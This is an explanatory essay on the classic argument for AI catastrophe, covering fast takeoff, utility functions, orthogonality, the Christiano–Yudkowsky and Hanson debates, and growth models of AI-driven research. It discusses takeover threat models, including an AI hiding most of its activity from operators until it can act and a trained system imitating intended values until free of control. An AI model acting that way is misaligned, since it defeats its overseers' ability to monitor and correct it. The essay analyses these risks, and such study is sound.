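# Fast takeoff and utility functions in arguments for AI risk

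## The classic argument for AI catastrophe and its two assumptions

The classic argument for AI catastrophe holds that if people built a machine much more capable than themselves, it would probably take control of the future away from humanity, and might kill everyone, unless its builders had given it almost exactly the right goal beforehand. Philosophers call a danger on this scale an existential risk. The argument took shape between the 1960s and the 2010s, mostly in the writings of the statistician I. J. Good, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

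The classic argument relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that AI will have a *fast takeoff*. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and it is fast if it is too short for institutions to respond while it is under way. The second is that an advanced AI has a *utility function*, an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the system's choices maximise the expected number. Many machine-learning researchers instead describe the systems they train as having learned dispositions or something like a character.

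### Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965 by later authors) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Popular quotations sometimes omit this proviso, but *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon 2021) includes it.

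Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he did not mean the argument mainly as a warning. He thought one would probably be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not undermine his reasoning about self-improvement. Most of the later debate is about the proviso.

Forty years later, Yudkowsky (2006) took up the argument in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He first argued against imagining an AI as a kind of person. Human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, he wrote, and two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. He proposed thinking of an AI instead as an "optimization process", a system that hits small targets in large search spaces. His example is a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city.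 He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that the car will end up at the airport. Similarly, people would be unable to predict a powerful AI's individual actions, and what would matter is the outcome those actions led to.

He also warned against inferring what an AI would do from what it could do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but we can't conclude that it would without a reason to think it would want to. The same mistake occurs in arguing that an AI will wipe us out because it could, or that it will cure diseases because it could.

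In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the claims about motive in the form philosophers now discuss. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined them with a long discussion of the intelligence explosion, including a scale of takeoff speeds from minutes to centuries. Its preface compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on themselves. In a review, Brundage (2015) judged the book clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.

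### The argument, premise by premise

None of the three authors set the argument out in numbered steps. A reconstruction that keeps what they share looks like this:

1. Machines that can design better machines will improve quickly and leave human ability far behind. *(Uses fast takeoff.)*
2. A very capable system pursues a fixed final goal, choosing whatever it expects to serve that goal best. *(Uses a utility function.)*
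3. Almost any final goal that is not exactly ours is dangerous when such a system pursues it. *(Uses a utility function.)*
4. There is no second attempt. If the first such system has the wrong goal, nobody will be in a position to correct it. *(Uses fast takeoff, with help from premise 2.)*

It follows that unless the builders get the goal right the first time, catastrophe is the likely result.

Good's reasoning supports only part of premise 1. It explains why machines would improve, since each one designs a better one, but not how fast. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could be slow or stop. The word "quickly" is therefore an extra assumption that needs its own evidence.

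Premise 2 is stronger than saying that a machine has a goal in the everyday sense. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) illustrates the difference with a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees and does nothing else. A system that maximised the chance of the room being at 68 degrees would upgrade the house, buy research and development, influence the local culture, and build a mining empire if that helped. Although both "aim" at the same temperature, only the second has an interest in controlling everything. Utility maximisation is the notion of goal-directedness that, as Grace points out, makes a large class of goals deadly, whereas a weaker notion might not.

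The goal also has to stay fixed. Bostrom argued that an agent has a reason to keep its final goal, because its future self is more likely to achieve the goal if it still has it. Yudkowsky gave the example of a pill that would make him enjoy murder. He would not knowingly take it, because he currently prefers that people not die. But a stable goal is hard to engineer, and getting it wrong is dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, gave this as its primary concern. According to MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), nobody knew how to create a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences.

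The standard illustration of premise 3 is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom imagined an AI whose sole final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the region of space and time that it can affect. Its utility function is U(w) = N(w), where N(w) is the number of paperclips in a possible future w. The maximiser ranks a future with a billion and one paperclips and nobody alive above a future with a billion paperclips and everyone alive. It does so because people do not appear in its utility function, not because it bears them malice. The atoms in people's bodies, and the land and energy they use, could go into making more paperclips. Because one more paperclip always raises the score, the system never has enough.

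The goal need not be silly for this to happen. Grace describes one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. They seem able to agree on red cubes, but they conflict when there is too little energy for both projects. *Instrumental convergence* is the general claim that very different final goals favour the same means.

Premise 4 depends on a shift in power from the programmers to the AI. Yudkowsky's chapter distinguishes a period when programmers can alter the AI's code without its consent from a later period when they can't. The AI keeps whatever goal it has when that later period begins. If takeoff is fast, the first system to reach this threshold determines the outcome before anyone has learned from a smaller failure. If takeoff is slow, weaker systems with faulty goals would come first, and their accidents would be visible while there was still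 time to change course.

That would weaken premise 4 considerably, but it would not remove the danger. Grace's own outline of the case for risk includes two routes to catastrophe. One is rapid destruction. In the other, AI systems gradually accumulate more power and resources than people because they are better at getting them, and rejecting fast takeoff does not rule this out.

Shorter versions of the argument can hide the assumptions. Müller and Cannon reduce it to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The phrase "out of human control" covers both premise 1 and premise 4, and a reader may accept it without noticing that it includes a claim about speed.

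In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical literature, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) advise treating arguments of this kind as attempts to show that their conclusions are plausible, not to prove them. They report opinions ranging from near-certainty of extinction to doubt that the risk is worth taking seriously. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 estimate falls between these, putting the risk at more than 10 per cent by 2070.

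### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It answers a common first reaction to the paperclip maximiser, which is that nothing so clever could have such a stupid goal. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

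Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is narrower than wisdom or good sense. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is completely indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought the man's preferences were irrational. Bostrom answered that the man might still plan flawlessly, and that planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

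The thesis also counts against the hope that a clever enough machine would discover moral truths and become good. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, moral knowledge alone would not motivate the paperclip maximiser to change its behaviour. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume, because even if some moral beliefs do motivate, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a highly intelligent system might never form them.

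Müller and Cannon accept the thesis on this narrow reading but deny that it helps the argument. They say a machine would need humanlike general intelligence to escape human control, and people with that kind of intelligence reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. A chess program has superhuman instrumental intelligence but is not a threat, because it has no information about anything outside the board. They conclude that the argument is invalid because "intelligence" means different things in its two premises.

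Bales and colleagues doubt this. Many people in history have had general intelligence and threatened large parts of humanity without any transformative self-examination. They also argue that the case for danger doesn't need a unified notion of intelligence, since it is enough for a system to be very good at the various tasks that help in gaining power.

That seems to answer the charge of invalidity, but part of the objection remains. A paperclip maximiser that reflected on its goal would judge each proposed revision by how many paperclips it led to, and so would keep the goal it had. But in a system with many values, some of them in conflict, reflection can set one value against another, as it does in people. So the force of Müller and Cannon's point depends on premise 2.

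The thesis is a claim about what is possible. It removes a reason for thinking AI would automatically be safe, and sceptics often accept this. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), replying to a list of premises that Yudkowsky had put to him, agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice". The thesis does not establish which goals real systems will have. Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with observing that safety depends on the goals AI systems actually develop, and that human intentions, training material and technical limits will constrain these goals.

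### How current systems are made

A *neural network* is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Text or images go in as lists of numbers, pass through many layers of multiplication and addition with a simple non-linear step in between, and come out as another list. The parameters start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training software measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

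The first stage of training a language model is *pretraining*. The network processes a huge body of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that followed, so the error is close to zero when it confidently predicts the right piece and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. To keep this error low, the network has to predict novels, court rulings, computer code and quarrels, and a network that does this well has learned a lot about the people who write them, including what they value.

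A pretrained model continues text and is not yet much of an assistant. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the system attempts a task without an example to copy and receives a score, called the *reward*. The training process then modifies the system to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can come from human raters, from a second network that imitates the raters, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests.

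The result is a *policy*, a mapping from inputs to actions. Researchers write it π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. A language model's action is to output the next piece of text, which may be part of an essay or a command that operates a computer.

Reinforcement learning searches for policies with high expected reward, but it takes a separate argument to show that the finished system wants reward. Reward is by definition only the number used to strengthen or weaken behaviour during training, and nobody writes a utility function into the network at any stage.

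### Why the history matters

Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote before there were general-purpose models pretrained on vast amounts of human writing, though neural networks already existed when Yudkowsky wrote his chapter. This difference matters most for premises 2 and 3.

Bostrom listed ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would want. Its designers might have given it a particular goal, or it might have inherited human motives because it was copied from a human brain. If neither applies, one could ask which means would be useful for almost any goal. A language model doesn't fit neatly into this list. Nobody engineered its goal in the sense Bostrom meant, and it isn't a copy of a brain, but it learned from a huge record of human thought, which loosely resembles inheritance. Bostrom also said that an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than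 one with human-like values. This is plausible for a program written by hand, but human-like values may well be easier to create in a network trained on human text.

Grace makes a similar objection to the word "exactly" in premise 3. Yudkowsky had argued that if a description of human values left out a single component, such as boredom, a maximiser that followed it could ruin the future. Grace replies that people make this kind of mistake when they write values down from memory, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Networks that learn faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, so a network that learned values from examples might come similarly close.

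Grace herself answers this with the objection that training might produce a system that understands its situation and imitates the intended values until it is free to act on others. A network can also represent human values accurately without acting on them. Her analogy shows that machines can learn complicated human things well, but it doesn't show what a trained system will do with what it has learned.

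The older writings also anticipated some features of current AI development. Yudkowsky described a path to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combined system works, and believe on weak evidence that it will be friendly. This is closer to current practice than the carefully designed AI he hoped for. In the same chapter, he considers a neural network trained to recognise human happiness from smiling faces and then used as the goal of a superintelligence. The network could pass every test in development, and the superintelligence could later fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles.

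The classic argument cannot simply be applied to current systems, but its age does not refute it. Analysts including Tom Adamczewski and Ben Garfinkel have since examined how much of the case for AI risk depends on its older assumptions. The first question is how fast AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and whether anyone could respond in the meantime. The second is what kind of goals such a system would have. On the *utility-function account*, its goals are best described by a single utility function that it maximises. On the *learned-values account*, its values are whatever dispositions training leaves in it, and these may be many, dependent on context and inconsistent with one another. The two descriptions may both be true of the same system, at different levels of detail or at different stages of its development, and whether they can be reconciled in this way affects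 how much of the classic argument still applies.

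## What counts as a fast takeoff, and the early arguments for one

People have used "fast takeoff" for three different claims. The first is that AI goes from human level to far beyond it in days or months. The second is that AI gets there by a jump well above its earlier trend. The third is that a single project gets there far ahead of everyone else. Stories about AI often combine all three, but any of them can be true without the others, so an argument for one may not support the rest.

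### Speed, jumps and leads

Bostrom defines the speed of a takeoff by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of his book, gives his thresholds as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Some moderate takeoffs would still be too short for institutions to respond, since few legislatures could write a law and start enforcing it in six months.

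Takeoff speed also depends on what is being measured. The slides for the talk *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish "capabilities takeoff speed", how quickly AI improves around human level, from "impact takeoff speed", how quickly its effect on the world grows. For example, a laboratory could have a superhuman system for a year while hospitals and power stations operated much as before.

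A sudden jump in AI progress is different from a fast takeoff. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict, and measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) If a score had been rising by two points a year and a new system raised it by twenty at once, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity if the existing trend is steep enough. A slow takeoff can also follow a discontinuity, as would happen if a breakthrough raised AI to human level overnight and it then stayed there for thirty years.

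A six-month lead matters little if the technology hardly changes in six months, but it matters more the faster the technology improves. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, points out in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that if a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else. But a very fast takeoff could also happen with many companies a few weeks apart, or with ideas leaking so quickly that nobody stayed ahead.

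### Christiano's test

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic output: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay in an online chat.

World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year means 100 per cent. So even Christiano's slow takeoff would include faster growth in world output than any living person has seen.

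Past growth may not always have passed this sort of test. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for past accelerations that skipped the slower doubling. The start of agriculture, around 9000 BC, may be one, since output seems unlikely to have doubled within the preceding 24,000 years, but records from that period are too sparse to be sure.

The same trajectory can count as a fast takeoff under one definition and not under another. Suppose AI matches human professionals at all intellectual work at the start of year 1. Its ability, on some agreed scale, doubles every two months, as it has for years. After eighteen months and nine doublings, it is about 500 times higher. Ten companies stay within two months of one another throughout. World output, which had been growing by 3 per cent a year, grows by 4 per cent in year 1 and 10 per cent in year 2, because building factories and getting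 regulatory approval take time. In year 3 it more than doubles.

This takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's thresholds, because it took eighteen months, but fast by Christiano's test, because output rose by only about 21 per cent in the four years before it doubled in a single year. There is no discontinuity in AI ability. No company is far ahead in time, although the first has about twice the ability of the last. Someone told only that AI progress would be "smooth" could easily have pictured something much more gradual.

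Christiano preferred to say that slower takeoff means faster progress. He thought the main disagreement was about the years before superintelligence. If takeoff is gradual, somewhat weaker systems transform the world first, so AI has larger effects sooner, and superintelligence arrives in a world already in upheaval. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. Large effects do come sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect those effects at a later date than people who expect a fast one.

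I think both statements are right about their own starting points, and the confusion comes from the terminology. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people will predictably take "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI is far away, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast or moderate takeoff start from a formula:

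rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula is true by definition, so any conclusion about takeoff speed depends on the assumptions added to it.

If I is a system's intelligence, O is the optimisation power applied to improving it, and R is its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve, then dI/dt = O/R. If people supply a constant effort and R stays constant, I grows linearly. If the system does the work itself, so that O is proportional to I, and R stays constant, I grows exponentially. But if R also rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and growth is linear again. If R rises faster than I, growth slows even though the system keeps getting more intelligent.

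Bostrom argued that the optimization power applied to improving AI (O) would rise twice. It would rise first when human-level AI attracted interest and investment, and again at the "crossover", the point beyond which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. He also thought that the system's resistance to improvement (R) would probably fall, or at least not rise much. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he did not exclude a slow one.

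*Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far an ordinary project is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent quicker to use. Its staff spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching the web, so the company saves 0.05 per cent of its work time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is far too weak to notice. To reach crossover, Google would need to supply most of what its employees depend on.

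The guide also tests the claim about investment against one case, renewable energy. Government funding rose steeply around the early 1980s, after the 1979 oil crisis, yet several measures of technological progress continued in almost straight lines. One case doesn't prove much, but it is a reason not to assume that more money and attention quickly speed up progress.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

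Crossover was close to the centre of a debate that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already had in 2008, mostly on a blog. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Many people would invent and improve many technologies over decades or longer, building on earlier ones, with no single moment of change. Yudkowsky thought that extra computing power and the AIs' own new abilities would take AI to superintelligence in a few hours to a few years, depending on where one started counting.

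The difference in dates reflected a disagreement about where improvement comes from. Hanson thought it came from the whole economy, so a single project that stopped trading ideas with everyone else would fall behind. He later criticised *Superintelligence* on the same point, doubting that one project could quickly match the capacity of the world. He also asked why the argument for an explosion doesn't apply to other tools that help people make better tools. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had proposed such a self-improving set of computer tools.

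Yudkowsky's answer, which he repeated in 2021, is that self-improving AI has no real precedent. People cannot read the source code of their own minds, or copy themselves and run experiments on the copies. The ability to do so distinguishes an AI from a better word processor and makes a powerful feedback loop possible, but Hanson could still reply that a program with access to its own code needs chips, data and other people's discoveries.

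Alexander thinks Hanson's position has aged badly in one respect, because Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Hanson's point about where improvement comes from doesn't depend on that prediction.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The best-known argument for a sudden change is the comparison between chimpanzees and people. Their brains are similar in design, and Yudkowsky estimates that they share at least 95 per cent of their "brain tech". Yet chimpanzees have far less than 10 per cent of the effect that humans have on the planet. If a small change to the brain enabled humans to build spaceships and nuclear weapons, a small change to an AI might have a comparably large effect.

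Christiano replies that natural selection favoured whatever helped chimpanzees leave descendants, not the ability to do science or build machines, so simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could lie unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful systems and will make such changes as soon as they find them. Alexander compares evolution to a firm that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales rise sharply, but only because it had overlooked something no ordinary firm would miss.

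*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting all along for the ability to accumulate culture, that is, to learn from others and build on what they know. The second is that AI developers will continually select for whatever makes their systems more capable. A reader commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* defends Christiano by arguing that developers needn't be good at this, because judging each system by its usefulness would make progress in usefulness gradual even if they searched as blindly as evolution does.

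Yudkowsky granted that the curve might look different when people are aiming for generality, but he thought the example was also evidence about what designs are possible. Natural selection shaped the human brain for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet the same brain can design a nuclear plant, and natural selection can't have added many genes to make that possible. So some small changes open up many fields at once, and AI developers could come across one whatever they were aiming for.

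This shows that such changes exist, but not how likely developers are to find one before they have built and sold many weaker general systems. We can't estimate that probability from a single case in evolution. The timescales are also a problem for both sides. About seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. Alexander calculates that the same fraction of the history of AI, counted from 1955, would be about one year. He calls the comparison very forced, but if it holds, even a transition with many intermediate steps would be too quick for Christiano's four-year doubling.

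### One missing insight

Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance could be very low if everything is ready except one key idea. Researchers would make little visible progress until they found the idea, and then they would suddenly have a working system.

Yudkowsky argued that a system with nineteen of the twenty necessary ideas need not have 95 per cent of the ability, let alone 95 per cent of the effect on the world, and he offered several precedents. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the *Flyer*, but none was simply a version that flew 80 per cent slower. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and 10 per cent of its transactions. He said that the Go program AlphaGo added only a little innovation to existing methods but still broke the trend in playing strength.

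One objection in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* is that this argument is not specific to intelligence. One could say that any unfinished technology is perhaps missing only one idea, but at a large scale this rarely seems to be true. Christiano's objection was about investment. Individual programmers had worked on computer Go until DeepMind, a large laboratory, took it up, and he said that one should expect big gains when that happens. He expected trillions of dollars to be going into AI by the time it can transform the world, and the leading projects to have already found the easy improvements. Single ideas would still rescue individual projects that were doing badly, but they would seldom advance the state of the art very far.

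The historical record favours Christiano's gradual view, though not overwhelmingly. AI Impacts has found no convincing reason to expect a large discontinuity in AI beyond the very low rate for technologies in general, and considers the question open. Its researchers did find ten large, well-documented jumps across 38 historical trends, but they chose trends likely to contain jumps, so that share overstates how common jumps are. Many of the jumps were also in a single feature of a technology rather than its overall value. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War, for example, sent shells about six times higher than anything launched before, but achieved little militarily. Nuclear weapons are the hard case for the gradual view, as Christiano acknowledged, because they were a jump in something that mattered a great deal.

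### Unused hardware

If the software for human-level AI arrives when the world already has far more computing power than the software needs, the AI's owners could make it much larger or faster by buying more machines. People call this surplus a hardware overhang. Bostrom described a similar reserve of "content". A human-level AI that could read very fast might take in the whole internet and quickly become much more capable.

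One objection, made in a comment on the reading guide, is that developers would already have used these resources. If hardware is cheap and helpful, a project struggling to reach human level will have bought plenty of it, and a system doesn't need human-level intelligence to read the internet. One possible reply is that a system may suddenly become able to use resources that it couldn't use before, but the overhang can't explain that sudden change. Another possible reply is that a human-level AI could earn or steal money to buy more hardware. This would matter a lot to a few people in a basement, but much less to a project with a government's budget.

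Language models have largely borne out the reply with respect to content. Developers pretrained them on much of the internet well before the models reached human level in most respects, so the models will already have learned from that text when they reach it.

The role of hardware is less settled. Yudkowsky imagined someone assembling the right parts of a general mind and then using a hundred times as many chips to make it a hundred times larger, with some of its thoughts running 10,000 times as fast as a person's. Heavy spending beforehand makes a hundredfold increase harder to buy, and Christiano said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. He also said people could create an overhang by accident. If they refused for a long time to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it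 could do, and then one day became willing, he thought a sudden takeoff was very likely.

### Self-improvement

Yudkowsky put most weight on self-improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that the available analogies lead to contradictory conclusions, and that the question should be how much more intelligence a mind gains by using the intelligence it has to produce more. Alexander retells one of the paper's examples, a partly hypothetical argument with the inventor Ray Kurzweil about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In it, Kurzweil expects the law to continue at the same pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asks him to imagine chip designers who think a million times as fast as people, so that a year of thought takes them 31 seconds, and asks whether they would still need a year and a half to produce the next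 generation of chips.

If thinking is what takes the time, thinking a million times faster would shorten the interval from a year and a half to 47 seconds. But nobody can build and equip a chip factory in 47 seconds, so the slower physical steps would set the pace. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, has similarly argued that faster thought can't speed up progress very much, because slower processes soon hold it back. Still, the example shows that one can't simply extend a trend that human researchers produced into a period when they no longer do the research. How short the new interval would be depends on what the work requires besides thought.

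Christiano replied to the argument from self-improvement that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation. If the reaction starts with a thousand neutrons, then after 10,000 generations there will almost certainly be none left if k is 0.999, but about 22 million if k is 1.001. A tiny difference in the mechanism can therefore determine whether a process dies out or explodes.

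The mathematics is correct, but Alexander doubts that it applies to AI research. He sees nothing there that corresponds to losing neutrons, since a system that keeps finding improvements will eventually make substantial progress, and the question is how long that takes. He also describes research as joint work by humans and AI. Programming assistants already did a little of the work in 2021, and later systems could do more and more of it before any could do it all. Yudkowsky has to assume either that there is a wide gap somewhere between doing a little of the work and doing all of it, or that AI will go from one to the other in hours or days. Alexander didn't see the evidence for either assumption.

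Christiano's alternative is still an intelligence explosion, but he claims that people would see it building up. In his picture, AI eventually makes all of AI research twice as fast. Doubling the speed again might take another six months, the next doubling three months, and so on. If each interval were half the one before, all the doublings after the first would fit into a year.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about

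By the end of the 2021 exchange, it was clearer where the two men actually disagreed. Both thought that AI could become vastly more capable than people and that this could be catastrophic. Christiano thought a gradual takeoff was more likely, but according to Alexander he gave a fast one a probability of about a third.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed first about whether a world-ending AI would have weaker predecessors. Christiano held that earlier systems would have done practically the same thing as any world-ending prototype, but less well. He argued that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier another could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to take off. Yudkowsky expected a "weird powerful prototype" with no such predecessor, because it would be the first to cross some threshold of generality or self-improvement.

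They also disagreed about whether precursors would show up in the economy. Yudkowsky expected output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", mainly because of regulation. He said that designing a vaccine already took about a day and that most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it, so better design would hardly help. An AI plotting against people, however, would not need permission. Christiano agreed that some places would refuse to build things, but thought it improbable that the whole world would refuse to build factories, solar panels, robots and chips.

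Yudkowsky's other reason was that an AI might conceal what it was doing. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its activity from its operators would have an incentive to wait, and one that could hide everything might act. Its ability could therefore improve smoothly while its behaviour changed suddenly. This argument also depends on the classic argument's other assumption, about goals, because the AI must already have its own aims and plan to avoid being caught.

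This left Yudkowsky and Christiano with very little to bet on, because both expected steady growth for some time and Yudkowsky's view permits it right up to the catastrophe. When Christiano asked whether it would be surprising for AI to be a big deal in ten years without being dangerously general, Yudkowsky said it would be mildly surprising. Some months later they settled on a question about how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave slightly higher odds of an early win, and Alexander advised readers to move only a little towards Yudkowsky's view if it happened. A theory that is compatible with almost any evidence before the catastrophe may still be true, but that evidence can't support it much.

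### Uneven abilities

Bostrom measures a takeoff from the point when AI reaches human level. This works if AI gains the various human abilities at about the same time, but it has not. Language models became better than most people at some tasks, including parts of programming and mathematics, while remaining worse at others that people find easy. Critics of the older definitions say this leaves no clear point to measure from.

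Cotra has a similar complaint about both ends of the interval, since people use "AGI" and "superintelligence" to mean different things. She says people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version of it in mind, which makes their takeoff look longer than it would on a stricter definition. She prefers to ask about progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year?

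In Cotra's description of the fast view, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology hardly changes, then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and everything they depend on, so the change is visible earlier and takes years. Many sceptics expect neither, and think automated science would speed up research modestly or merely keep it from stagnating.

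Christiano's test avoids the problem of choosing a starting date, because it uses only figures for world output. But it can't show early on whether a takeoff is fast. Output has not yet doubled in four years or in one, so the test has no result yet. Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether takeoff has begun, if one goes by what AI can do for programmers and the other goes by world output.

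## Growth models of AI systems that do AI research

Bostrom's formula divides the effort going into AI by how hard AI is to improve, but it doesn't specify how either quantity changes over time. Economists have equations that do, which they developed to explain economic growth, which depends on research. Several people have since adapted these equations to AI systems that do AI research.

### Jones's equation

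The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. In models of AI, A usually stands for efficiency, the amount of useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power, or compute.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, because some researchers repeat each other's work and all of them spend time coordinating.

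The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers can discover each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). If β is 0.6, every doubling of A cuts the percentage growth a fixed staff can achieve by about a third. Other fields follow a similar pattern. Keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reports considerable agreement that constant research effort does not produce constant proportional progress, at least by one common measure of progress.

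With a fixed number of researchers, then, growth slows down. But if AI can do the research, better AI also means more researchers. The amount of AI labour is L = CA, where C is the compute available for research. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, the speed of progress is proportional to A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β is the *growth exponent*. When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if p is above 1, and more time if p is below 1, although progress never stops.

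The growth exponent is above 1 exactly when the *returns ratio*, λ/β, is above 1. This ratio is easier to estimate than λ and β separately. If research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write r for the returns ratio, while the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes r for the growth exponent. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but away from it their values generally differ. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, the returns ratio is 1.33 and the growth exponent is 1.2.

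### Two worked cases

Suppose that A starts at 1, dA/dt = A^p per year, λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6. Doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which makes research 2^0.8 (about 1.74) times as productive. It also makes each further percentage gain 2^0.6 (about 1.52) times as hard. The first effect is about 15 per cent larger than the second, so growth speeds up.

The exact solution is A = (1 − t/5)^(−5), with t in years. The first doubling takes about 7.8 months, and each later one is about 13 per cent shorter. A passes 1,000 after about three years and nine months, and a million less than a year after that. As t approaches five years, A grows without limit, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then.

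Now suppose λ is only 0.4 and β is still 0.6. The growth exponent is 0.8, and the solution is A = (1 + t/5)^5. The first doubling takes about 8.9 months, and each later one takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before. A reaches 32 after five years, about 1,000 after 15 years and about a million after 75 years.

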